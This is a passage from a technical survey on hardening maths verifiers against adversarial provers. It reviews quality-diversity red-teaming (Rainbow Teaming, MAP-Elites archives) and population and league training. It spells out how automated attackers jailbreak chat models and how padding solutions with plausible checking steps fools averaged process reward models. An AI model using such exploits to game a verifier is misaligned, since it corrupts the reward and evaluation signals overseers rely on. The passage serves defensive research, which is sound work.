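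Active Attacks is the easiest to adapt, since the OpenAI loop already retrained the verifier and restarted the prover every round. The retraining would have to include correct solutions, whereas Yun and colleagues used only refusals. It would also have to continue until the verifier rejects new examples of the current exploit. Otherwise, the restarted prover will probably find that exploit again.

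## Keeping an archive of attacks with quality-diversity search

A novelty reward changes what an attacker learns to write, but the attacker can still forget an exploit it has stopped using. Quality-diversity search stores attacks outside the attacker, in an archive. The archive is a grid with one cell for each kind of attack, and each cell holds the best attack of that kind found so far. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time stays in the archive even after the search finds one that works 60 per cent of the time, as long as the two belong in different cells. The method comes from evolutionary computation, which improves a collection of candidate solutions by copying, altering and selecting them. Most work applying it to language models targets chat models, and very little targets verifiers.

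### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it, a problem they call deception. In one test, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze. A search that rewards finishing close to the exit favours robots that drive into dead ends near it. In the harder maze, the true route first passes through places that score much worse, so the search discards robots that have begun to follow that route.

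Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a candidate x for behaving unlike earlier candidates. Its reward is the sparseness of the region around x:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ

The neighbours come from the current candidates and from a permanent record of behaviours that were new when they first appeared. A candidate enters the record if its sparseness exceeds a threshold. The experimenter chooses the distance function dist for each task. For a robot, it could be the distance between the places where two runs ended. Only the nearest neighbours count, so a candidate in a crowded region scores low even if all the other behaviours are far away.

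In the maze, novelty search needed significantly fewer trials to find a robot that reached the exit than the search that rewarded closeness to it. Lehman and Stanley explain that a task limits how many behaviours are possible, since a body can only move in so many ways, so the search for new ones doesn't go on forever. That argument is weaker for maths solutions, which can be wrong in endless ways. A verifier rejects most wrong solutions, so an attacker that looked only for new errors would mostly collect failed attacks.

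### MAP-Elites, step by step

MAP-Elites brings success back into the search, but only as a contest between similar candidates. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as follows:

1. Choose a fitness measure, which gives the quality of any candidate, and a few features along which candidates should vary. Divide each feature into bins. Every combination of bins is a cell.
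2. Generate some random candidates. Measure the features and fitness of each, put it in its cell, and keep only the fittest where several share a cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant (a mutation), or combine the occupants of two cells.
4. Measure the new candidate's features and fitness.
5. Store the candidate if its cell is empty or if it beats the occupant, which the search then deletes. Otherwise discard the candidate.
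6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out or the archive is full enough.

Two of these steps work against collapse. A new exploit competes only with the one already in its cell, so a strong exploit can't replace those in other cells. Parents come from all filled cells with equal probability, whereas an attacker trained on success alone relies more and more on its best exploit.

Searching all the cells at once can also produce better solutions in each one. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and sorted them by total connection cost and modularity. Across 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a search for performance alone, and its best network also performed better. Some of the winning networks had ancestors that were often from distant parts of the map, so mediocre networks in one region had led to good ones in another.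 They published these experiments as a preliminary draft.

Coverage is the share of cells the search has filled. A cell can stay empty because no candidate has its combination of features or because the search failed to find one, and you can't tell which from the archive alone. The quality-diversity score (QD-score) is the total fitness of all entries, so it rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an existing entry. *Quality Diversity* (2016) used this score to compare search methods in mazes.

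### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) say that *Rainbow Teaming* was the first work to apply this kind of search to attacks on language models. Their archive for chat models had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Llama 2 70B served as both the mutator, which writes new attacks, and the judge.

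Each iteration picks an attack from the archive and a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. The mutator rewrites the attack twice, first for the destination's risk category and then for its style. If the result's wording is too similar to its parent's, the search drops it. Otherwise the judge compares the target's replies to the new attack and to the one already in the cell, and the cell keeps whichever attack drew the less safe reply. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they score one, and because a score on a fixed scale can't distinguish between attacks that have reached the maximum.

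After 2,000 iterations, about 92 per cent of the attacks in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 per cent worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A version that wrote every attack from scratch did worse, as did one that mutated attacks only within their own cell. Removing the similarity filter raised success from 92 to 99 per cent, but Self-BLEU, the measure of repeated wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, the search copied its most effective attacks into many cells almost unchanged, so a full archive can contain very little variety.

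To harden Llama 2-chat 7B, Samvelyan and colleagues then built 15 archives of attacks against it, trained it to refuse the attacks in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three.

| Test | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the three held-back archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| A different attack method, PAIR | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search against the current model | 92% | 39% |

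The first row, where the model looks almost immune, uses attacks that came from the same search as the training attacks, used the same ten styles, and suited the model as it was before hardening. When the search could adapt to the hardened model, 39 per cent of the attacks in its new archive worked. That is less than half the original rate, and the model's scores on maths and general knowledge barely changed. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds to help further, but did not run them. They also did not compare the archive with an equally large set of less varied attacks, so the gain may be due as much to the number of attacks as to their variety.

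### Several attackers that share one archive

Rainbow Teaming evolves individual attacks and trains no attacker. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses an archive to train attackers by reinforcement learning. It defines diversity by what an attack does: the risk category of the reply it draws, from a list of 14, and the attack style, from a list of 11. That gives 154 cells. Training names a category c and a style s, and the attacker earns

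r(c, s, x) = average over replies y of p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)

where r(x, y) is a safety classifier's probability that reply y is unsafe, and the other two factors are the probabilities, according to judge models, that the attack x belongs in the requested cell. An attacker that always falls back on role play earns almost nothing when the request is for slang. Unlike a novelty bonus, this reward can't grow when the attacker pads its text.

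A single attacker tends to leave parts of the grid uncovered, so the method trains four small attackers and gives each a share of the styles. It divides the grid by style because a style usually carries over easily from one risk category to another. Every 400 steps it reassigns the styles. The attackers take turns, and each receives the unassigned style it already writes most often. The archive also stores past attacks for training. Each cell holds several attacks, and a new one replaces the weakest when the cell is full. Each attacker trains only on its assigned cells.

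The table gives coverage, then the QD-score, against three chat models. The highest possible score is 154.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| One attacker, success only | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| One flow-network attacker | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

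Against Llama, the four attackers' score per filled cell is about 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the flow network. Their gain comes from filling more cells with attacks of about the same strength.

In tests on weaker models, several ordinary flow-network attackers did better than a single one. Storing their attacks in the grid improved the result, and rewarding them for hitting the requested cell improved it further. Having more than one attacker seems to matter more than the exact number. Against Gemma, two attackers covered 96 per cent of the grid and eight covered 98 per cent.

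Part of this success is built in, because training rewards the same kind of label that coverage counts. As a check, a model not used in training relabelled the styles of the finished attacks. The QD-scores fell by 2 to 10 per cent, and the method stayed ahead on all three targets. This supports the claim that the attacks vary in style, at least as language models label style. The experiments do not include hardening a model on the attacks.

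### The one archive built for a verifier

Archive research in 2026 has continued to focus on chat models. *EvoFlint* (2026) evolves strategies for multi-turn attacks, and had 39 named strategies after five generations. Its attacks succeeded 72.1 per cent of the time on average across four models, against 44.0 per cent for the best rival, though it presents its map of weak spots as more important than the success rate. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) sorts attacks by strategy, encoding and length, and *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses type of harm instead of length.

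Work on verifiers is scarce. The clear example is *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026), which studies verifiers that score each step of a solution. Shihab and Afrin started from correct solutions to grade-school maths problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong while raising the verifier's score. An edit's fitness was the size of that rise, or zero if the edit left the answer right or lowered the score.

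The grid had five kinds of edit and five sizes. An edit could add a confident but unjustified conclusion, pad the solution with plausible checking steps, state a wrong conclusion in authoritative language, replace the final number with a nearby one, or repeat the wrong answer. The main finding concerned padding, which produced 44 exploits against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1.

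Padding worked because the score for the whole solution was the average of the step scores. Suppose that a solution has k steps with average score r̄, and an attacker adds m steps with average score ū. The average then changes by

m / (k + m) · (ū − r̄)

Four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.7. Adding four harmless checks at 0.95 each raises the average to 0.825, although the bad step is still there. If the verifier uses the lowest step score instead, the result stays at 0.1 regardless of padding. When Shihab and Afrin switched the same model from the average to the lowest score, they found one exploit instead of 44. They don't recommend this as a general fix, because an attacker can still rewrite the bad step. A second verifier, from RLHFlow, was also vulnerable, but its score never rose by more than 0.005.

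They then hardened the Qwen verifier and attacked it again. The exploit rate fell from 14.8 per cent to between 3.7 and 7.4 per cent, and the worst attack's gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The verifier also became better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones, but Shihab and Afrin credit the improvement to training on attacks at all, not to the archive's diversity. This negative result is the most direct evidence on whether an archive's variety helps a verifier, but it is narrow. If most of the damage came from padding, the archive exposed few separate weaknesses, and a verifier with more of them might benefit more from a varied archive.

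### Why high coverage does not rule out a bad cell

Shihab and Afrin distinguish three meanings of "coverage". A cell is visited if the search has tried at least one valid attack there, exploited if an attack there succeeded, and repaired if there is a valid upper limit on how badly any attack there can still fool the hardened verifier. Training the verifier on one attack from a cell does not make the cell repaired.

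Let ρ be the repaired share of the cells and ε the limit on the damage left in them. Let U be the worst damage in any other cell before hardening, and ζ the most that hardening could have worsened such a cell. Then

average damage ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · (U + ζ)

worst damage ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ

With ρ = 0.8, ε = 0.05, U = 0.55 and ζ = 0, the average damage is at most 0.15, but the worst damage may still be 0.55. Only the average falls steadily as coverage rises.

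To illustrate this, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells, each with a known damage value of at most 1, and reset each cell to a low value once the search reached it. When the search had covered 82 per cent of the cells, the worst remaining damage was 0.95. It fell to 0.62 at 96 per cent and to 0.15 with one cell left.

A guarantee about the worst case requires a way to measure the distance between attacks. If every possible attack is within r of one the developer has checked, and damage changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the worst damage is at most ε + L · r. Both r and L are very hard to establish for written solutions. Two attacks in the same cell may have little in common, and a new kind of edit may lie outside the grid.

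### An archive for the invented maths verifier

Consider again the invented verifier with weaknesses A to E, which accepts wrong solutions that exploit them 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. Each entry in the archive is a recipe for introducing an error into a solution, such as mixing two units in the opening step. A language model applies the recipe to 100 problems, and the recipe's fitness is the share of the resulting wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. A recipe that triggers weakness A every time scores 60 per cent, and one that triggers it half the time scores 30 per cent.

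One axis of the archive is the type of error, which can be units (A), an unsupported step (B) or rounding (C). The other is the error's position in the solution. The archive starts with three recipes, and each round tries four mutations.

| Round | Parent | Cell of the new recipe | New recipe succeeds | Occupant succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Units, first third | Units, last third | 50% | Empty | Stored |
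| 1 | Units, first third | Units, first third | 20% | 30% | Discarded |
| 1 | Step, middle third | Step, middle third | 35% | 20% | Replaces occupant |
| 1 | Rounding, last third | Rounding, first third | 25% | Empty | Stored |
| 2 | Units, last third | Units, first third | 55% | 30% | Replaces occupant |
| 2 | Units, last third | Step, last third | 40% | Empty | Stored |
| 2 | Step, middle third | Rounding, middle third | 5% | Empty | Stored |
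| 2 | Rounding, first third | Rounding, first third | 15% | 25% | Discarded |

Here is the archive itself, with each cell's success rate at the start, after round 1 and after round 2.

| Error type | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 30% → 30% → 55% | Empty | Empty → 50% → 50% |
| Unsupported step | Empty | 20% → 35% → 35% | Empty → Empty → 40% |
| Rounding | Empty → 25% → 25% | Empty → Empty → 5% | 10% → 10% → 10% |

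Coverage rises from 33 to 56 to 78 per cent, and the QD-score from 0.60 to 1.50 to 2.20. The best recipes in the three rows succeed 55, 40 and 25 per cent of the time, close to the true 60, 40 and 30. But coverage counts the rounding recipe that works 5 per cent of the time as a filled cell, and four cells at 55 per cent with five empty ones would also give a QD-score of 2.20.

The grid can't reveal D or E, because it has no row for missing cases or for equations that don't match the problem. Suppose a mutation produces a recipe that leaves out a case and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The labeller has to choose one of three rows and will probably call it an unsupported step. In the last third, the recipe is discarded because the cell already holds one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. In the first third, it fills an empty cell but is mislabelled. Either way, a developer who reads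 the grid won't learn that the verifier ignores missing cases. Adding a row for "other" errors that can hold many entries, and having a person read them, would catch some of these.

Cells with different names can also share a weakness. Position makes no difference to this verifier, so the seven filled cells represent three weaknesses, and drawing equally from them gives 2.9 effective families, not 7. The grid would be more misleading for a verifier that accepts any solution whose last line claims the answer was checked. Recipes that add this line would win every cell, and the grid would appear to show nine separate weaknesses. Shihab and Afrin could identify padding because it had its own row. When a shared weakness has no row, hardening a copy of the verifier on one cell and testing it on the others would reveal that they are connected.

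### Choosing the axes by hand or learning them

Axes chosen by hand are readable, and they stay the same from one round to the next, so a developer can compare coverage over time. But they limit the search to what their designer thought of, and each added axis multiplies the number of verdicts needed. Five error types, three positions, two settings for a closing check and ten topics make 300 cells, so trying one recipe per cell on 100 problems takes 30,000 verdicts. The designer's choices also affect the score. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* acknowledges that a different list of styles would change its QD-scores, and leaves testing this to future work.

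A developer can instead derive the axes from the attacks, much as the strategy dictionary of He and colleagues does for prompt injections. A dictionary of errors might include a category for missing cases even if nobody had listed it in advance. But it can only contain what the attacker has already found, so a collapsed attacker would yield several versions of one exploit. Rebuilding the dictionary also changes the cells, so the old and new coverage figures can't be compared. It seems sensible to report coverage on a fixed grid and add a row whenever the learned categories include something the grid lacks.

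The features a developer wants to read about may also be poor guides for the search. *Quality Diversity* calls a feature aligned if finding new values of it tends to produce better candidates. A robot's final position in a maze is aligned, because a search that keeps reaching new places eventually reaches the exit. The direction the robot faces along the way is unaligned, because it can try every combination of directions without getting out. An earlier study by the same researchers found that unaligned features often slow the search. Their remedy is to run two grids at once, one for each kind of feature, taking parents equally from both and offering every new candidate to each.

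Error type is probably unaligned, since a new type of error isn't necessarily closer to fooling the verifier. If the verifier scores each step, a second grid could sort attacks by their lowest step score, since raising that score brings a wrong solution closer to acceptance.

### False entries

An archive keeps the highest score that each cell has ever received, so it also keeps scores that are too high by chance. Suppose ten recipes each have a true success rate of 20 per cent, and the search tests each on only ten problems. There is a 72 per cent chance that at least one will score 40 per cent or more. That recipe then occupies the cell, and a better recipe with a true rate of 30 per cent will usually fail to replace it. With 100 problems per recipe, such an inflated score would almost never occur. Retesting the occupant whenever a challenger appears also helps, and Rainbow Teaming's direct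 comparisons have some of this effect.

Systematic errors by the judge don't average out. In a separate test on cybersecurity, Samvelyan and colleagues filled archives of 100 attacks on four models, and the automatic judge rated every attack successful. Human experts agreed for 94 and 92 per cent of the attacks on the two smaller models, and for 80 per cent on the two larger ones. By contrast, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* reports that its scorer misjudged about 12 per cent of a sample of 50 replies, always by missing a success, which makes some cells look safer than they are.

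*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* uses the same model judge to evolve its attacks and to score them. This makes the scores consistent, but any quirk of the judge affects both the search and the final result. *EvoFlint* also relies on a single judge for its evaluation and acknowledges that it did not test how much the ranking of methods depends on that judge.

The most damaging false entry in an archive of attacks on a verifier is a correct solution that the answer key marks as wrong. A good verifier accepts correct work nearly every time, so this entry scores close to 100 per cent and can't be displaced, and real exploits in that cell stay out of the training data. The entries with the highest success rates are therefore the first to recheck.

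## Training against a population of attackers

Population training keeps several varied attackers, rather than an archive of varied attacks, and trains one verifier on the wrong solutions they produce. The hope is that when one attacker settles on unit errors, another will settle on missing cases. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, image classifiers and games, with some from chat models.

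Developers can build a population in several ways:

- They can train attackers in parallel. The attackers may start from different models, or from one model with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in training.
- They can keep frozen copies of past attackers in a pool, so that the verifier goes on training against old exploits. Kirchner and colleagues' mixture of earlier provers is a pool of this kind, and replaying stored attacks when training a reward model has a similar effect.
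- They can set up a league, whose members have different opponents or goals. The attackers in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, which each took a share of the attack styles, come close to this.

### One attacker, the average or the worst

Let S(θ, φ) be the success rate of attacker φ against verifier θ. With one attacker, hardening looks for the verifier against which the best attack does least well:

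min_θ max_φ S(θ, φ)

With n attackers, it can minimise their average success, where each attacker φᵢ still tries to do as well as it can:

min_θ (1/n) · Σᵢ max_φᵢ S(θ, φᵢ)

Or it can minimise the success of whichever member does best:

min_θ maxᵢ S(θ, φᵢ)

Each objective also needs a penalty for rejecting correct solutions.

Suppose one attacker writes unit errors and another writes unsupported steps. Hardening could produce any of three verifiers, all of which treat correct work equally well. The numbers are invented.

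| Verifier | Unit errors accepted | Unsupported steps accepted | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 40% | 21% | 40% |
| Y | 5% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Z | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Training against the unit-error attacker alone favours X, training on the average favours Y, and training on the worst member favours Z. If the verifier will supply the reward for another model, Z may be the safest choice, since that model can concentrate on whatever the verifier accepts most often. However, Z accepts more than three times as many unit errors as Y. A weighted average would also pick Z if the unsupported-step attacker had more than 65 per cent of the weight, so a developer can approximate the worst-member objective by shifting weight towards the attacker that is currently doing best. *CARE* (2024), which tests defences for security software, mentions earlier work that called training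 on the average "Avg" and training on the worst member "Max".

A defence can do well on average and still fail badly against some attacks. In a 2017 competition for image classifiers, the winning defence averaged 95.3 per cent accuracy over the submitted attacks but scored only 11.8 per cent on some of them, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2017). Another entry stayed at or above 53.6 per cent on every attack. However, training only against the worst attacks can make a model too cautious. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes how simulated robots trained this way may do worse when the attack is weak or absent. A verifier with the same fault would reject correct work.

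The table treats the attackers as fixed. If every attacker could find the best possible attack on any verifier, the three objectives would be identical, because all attackers would reach the same maximum. A population can help only because real attackers are imperfect learners that may stop at different exploits.

### Simulated robots with one adversary or several

In robust reinforcement learning, a robot learns to move while an adversary interferes, so that it can cope with conditions it hasn't met. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) compares training against one adversary with training against several. The adversary adds a small push to each of the robot's actions, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. In the population version, each episode uses one adversary picked at random, and of the adversaries, only that one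 learns from it.

They give the example of a robot learning to walk east in a wind. If the only adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to push back all the time, which can unbalance it when the wind stops. With several adversaries, a robot that learns only to cancel the north wind is vulnerable to an adversary that blows from the south.

Vinitsky and colleagues then swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained against one adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against one from any other run, while robots trained against three did well against all of them. The next table shows the average reward over ten seeds in eight test worlds with altered friction that none of the adversaries could reproduce exactly.

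| Simulated robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The population of adversaries helped a great deal on Hopper, somewhat on Half-Cheetah, and almost not at all on Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help. One of their guesses is that a larger population is more likely to include at least one strong adversary.

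The swap test would be easy to apply to verifiers. A developer could harden two copies with different seeds, then attack each with the sneaky provers from the other run. If these provers succeeded much more often than the ones each verifier had trained against, that would mean the verifiers had learned to block particular provers.

### Attacks borrowed from other classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues studied image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering an image very slightly. One attack that needs little compute uses the classifier's own gradient to take a single step in the direction that most increases its error. Classifiers trained on such attacks learned to make their gradients misleading. This weakened attacks that used those gradients, but the classifiers stayed vulnerable to attacks computed on other classifiers. Ensemble adversarial training therefore takes some of the training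 attacks from other classifiers, whose weights stay fixed.

The table gives the error rates of one classifier, Inception v3, under different kinds of training. The last column shows its highest error across attacks built on other models not used in training.

| Source of training attacks | Unaltered images | One-step attacks on the classifier itself | Worst attack from unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
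| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Itself and two frozen models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three frozen models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Adding the third frozen model lowered the error on attacks from unseen models by only 0.6 points. It raised the error on attacks against the classifier itself by 13.3 points, because these made up a quarter of the training attacks instead of a third. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from separating the attacks from the classifier in training, and that diversity added only a little. The classifiers remained vulnerable to stronger attacks that used their own gradients, and later work found transferred attacks that lowered their accuracy.

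The equivalent for a verifier is to include in its training some attacks from provers that trained against other verifiers. This may be worth doing even with a small population.

### From a pool of past players to a league

A verifier that trains only against the newest attacker can go round in circles. It may learn to catch unit errors, lose that skill while learning to catch unsupported steps, and then fall for unit errors again. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general way of using a pool to avoid this. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), would harden a verifier as follows:

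1. Start with one verifier and one attacker.
2. Measure how often each attacker in the pool beats each stored verifier, and put the results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each side, meaning the probability of drawing each member.
4. Train a new attacker against verifiers drawn from their mixture, and a new verifier against attackers drawn from theirs.
5. Add both to the pool, fill in the missing cells of the table and repeat from step 3.

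Several older methods differ only in the mixture of opponents they train against. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the newest opponent and can cycle. Fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, and Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on a similar mixture. The double oracle method uses a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, which is a pair of mixtures where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

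Lanctot and colleagues see a drawback in both equal weights and equilibrium weights. Equal weights don't account for how good the opponents are, so training can keep producing the same reply. An equilibrium can give some opponents no weight, which leaves the new player unprepared for them. The researchers therefore give every member of the pool a minimum probability.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" reports a test of a parallel version of PSRO (policy-space response oracles) on laser tag, a game in a simulated maze. Players that had only trained together lost between 34 and 72 per cent of their combined score, depending on the map, when paired with players from another training run. Players trained by parallel PSRO with ten levels of opponents lost between 5.5 and 15 per cent. Training against a pool of opponents therefore reduced overfitting to familiar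 partners, though the experiment tested game players, not judges of written work.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents. Its final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), every agent periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. The main agents train against all the frozen copies and against themselves. Main exploiters train only against the main agents, and league exploiters train against all the frozen copies. After adding a copy, an exploiter can reset to the agent it started from, which had learned from human games.

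In verifier hardening, the verifier takes the place of the main agent. A main exploiter would be a sneaky prover trained only against the current verifier. A league exploiter would train against every stored verifier, which should help it find weaknesses that no round of hardening has fixed. Restarting both exploiters would keep them from relying on exploits that no longer work, much as Yun and colleagues' resets did.

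### A population of red-team chat models

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied PSRO to chat models with three billion parameters. The attackers tried to draw harmful replies over three turns of conversation, and the defenders were chat models, not verifiers. In each iteration, a new attacker learned against a mixture of past defenders, and a new defender against a mixture of past attackers. The attacker's objective was

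U(attacker, defender mixture) + τ · Σᵢⱼ D(ζᵢ, ζⱼ)

where U is the payoff from harmful replies, ζᵢ is a vector that summarises the meaning of member i's output, D is a distance, and τ sets the weight of diversity. The sum covers every pair in the population, including the new member.

Ma and colleagues tracked exploitability, the total that attacker and defender could still gain by switching to their best responses. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. The success rate of human-written opening prompts fell from 52 to 1 per cent. A defender trained alone against a fixed attacker resisted that attacker but gave mostly harmful replies to an attacker from the population.

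They also tested two attackers from the population, from iterations 5 and 12, on chat models that neither had trained against. The table gives the success rate in the third turn of the conversation.

| Target | Attacker trained against a fixed defender | Population, iteration 5 | Population, iteration 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5, 7 billion parameters | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 24% | 23% | 56% |
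| Mistral, 7 billion | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| Llama 2-chat, 70 billion | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The later attacker was much stronger, while the one from iteration 5 beat the baseline on only one of these four targets. But these results are for single members and don't show what the population contributed. The baseline differed in three ways at once, with a fixed opponent, no pool and no diversity term. Ma and colleagues also measured variety mainly by word overlap, topic and the form of the request, so their results provide little evidence about weakness diversity.

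More recent work on chat models helps only indirectly. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* used several attackers but did not harden a model against them. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers of two sizes against the same kind of defender, but in separate runs, so no defender was trained against both.

### Why members become copies

Vinitsky and colleagues did not reward their adversaries for differing from one another. They relied on chance, initializing each adversary as a network with random weights, so the adversaries shared no learned behavior at the start. They expected the adversaries to end up identical if the robot could fail in only one way.

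Language-model attackers start with much more in common. Ma and colleagues, for example, began every attacker from the same fine-tuned model. With one starting model, a new seed only draws different attacks from the same distribution. If the attackers also share a reward, training tends to push them all towards the same exploit.

In the example of the invented verifier with weaknesses A to E, an attacker's initial preference for a less successful exploit fades quickly. Exploit A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Under the simple rule that multiplies each exploit's share by its success rate, the odds of B against A shrink by a third every round. A member of the population that starts by writing nine B attacks for every A attack therefore writes more A than B after six rounds.

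Hardening the verifier doesn't make the attackers diverge either. When the verifier learns to block attack A, they all move to B. Eight attackers then give the verifier roughly the same attacks, in the same order, as one attacker would have. Kwon and colleagues found only a few clusters among the success-only attacker's attacks across runs with several seeds.

Random seeds may matter more against a strong verifier. If only one attack in several hundred succeeds, different members of the population may find different exploits first, and a single success has a large effect on a GRPO update. These differences could last for some time if the better exploits are too rare for a member to sample.

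### Keeping the members apart

One remedy is to add a diversity term between members to the objective, as Ma and colleagues do. But unless its distance measure compares only the errors in the solutions, each member could satisfy the term with its own kind of padding.

Sharing the reward is a simpler version that needs only a label for each exploit. If k members rely on the same exploit, each earns that exploit's success rate divided by k. In the invented example, two members on A would earn 30 per cent each, so one of them would do better to switch to B and earn 40. With eleven members, five would settle on A, three on B, two on C and one on D. None would choose E, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A twelfth member would earn 10 per cent from any of the five exploits, so even it would have no reason to prefer E. Sharing spreads the attackers out, but a small population still leaves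 the weakest exploits unused.

Using different base models gives the members different starting habits, since a model from another family may make other kinds of mistakes and tend toward other arguments. However, a strong shared reward could still make the members more alike over a long training run. A developer can also vary the models that members train against. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers trained against a relatively strong chat model produced attacks that transferred better to unseen models, so one member could train against a stronger verifier than the one being hardened.

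Separate goals seem the most dependable remedy, because members then stop competing for the same reward. One prover might earn reward only for missing cases and another only for equations that don't match the problem. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with assigned goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, which had none. As with the rows of an archive, the limitation is that someone has to think of the goals. Leaving one or two members free to use any exploit would partly make up for this.

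### How many members, and at what cost

If the total number of attacks stays the same, adding attackers means each gets less training. Suppose that a round has 16,000 attacks in groups of 16, and that 4 per cent of a new attacker's attempts succeed. A single attacker gets 1,000 groups, of which about 480 contain at least one success to learn from. With eight attackers, each gets 125 groups, of which only about 60 contain a success. The verifier then does much of its training against weak attacks.

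Vinitsky and colleagues expected this effect and kept total experience fixed while varying the number of adversaries. On Hopper, test reward rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. They stopped at eleven, where their machines ran out of memory, and they don't claim to have shown that less training per adversary caused the decline. On Lanctot and colleagues' hardest laser-tag map, the loss from switching partners was 24.6 per cent with three levels, 15.6 with five and 15.0 with ten.

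These results suggest starting with three to five attackers, but they come from work on games and robots. The right number for a verifier depends on how many weaknesses it has. Liu and colleagues proved that for some problems a near-optimal set of defenders must be large, even when there are only two states and two actions.

Filling in PSRO's payoff table also takes compute, but much less than training. With ten attackers and ten verifiers, the table has 100 cells, which takes 20,000 verdicts at 200 attacks per cell. Adding one more of each creates 21 new cells. Games with long episodes take more compute to play out, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove that step.

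### Signs that a member adds nothing

The number of successful attacks in the pool is a poor guide, as He and colleagues' comparison of PISmith with RL-Hammer suggested.

A better test starts from the pairwise protocol of Kwon and colleagues, who hardened a chat model on one method's attacks and then attacked it with another's. In this invented example with four provers, each figure is the share of a prover's attacks that a verifier accepts.

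| Prover | Original verifier | Hardened on P | Hardened on Q | Hardened on P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 4% | 46% | 3% |
| Q | 40% | 38% | 5% | 4% |
| R | 30% | 29% | 28% | 27% |
| S | 30% | 3% | 28% | 2% |

R is more worth keeping than S, although both do worse than P and Q against the original verifier. In the last column, R still succeeds 27 per cent of the time once the weaknesses that P and Q exploit are gone. S fails wherever P fails, so it is probably a weaker copy of P.

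Liu and colleagues' idea of a dominated policy makes this more precise. They use it to prune a set of defenders, but it also applies to attackers. A prover is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every possible verifier. P dominates S in all four columns, and no mixture dominates R. Since no one can test every verifier, the columns should at least include a verifier hardened on all the other members.

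Developers can make the same comparison during training. If a new attacker does no better against the current verifiers than the existing attackers do, the population has stopped finding new weaknesses. There may be few left, or the new attacker may have had too little training or started from the same model as the rest. Training another attacker from a different model, with a larger budget, would help distinguish these explanations.

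## Generating errors by rule or from a catalogue

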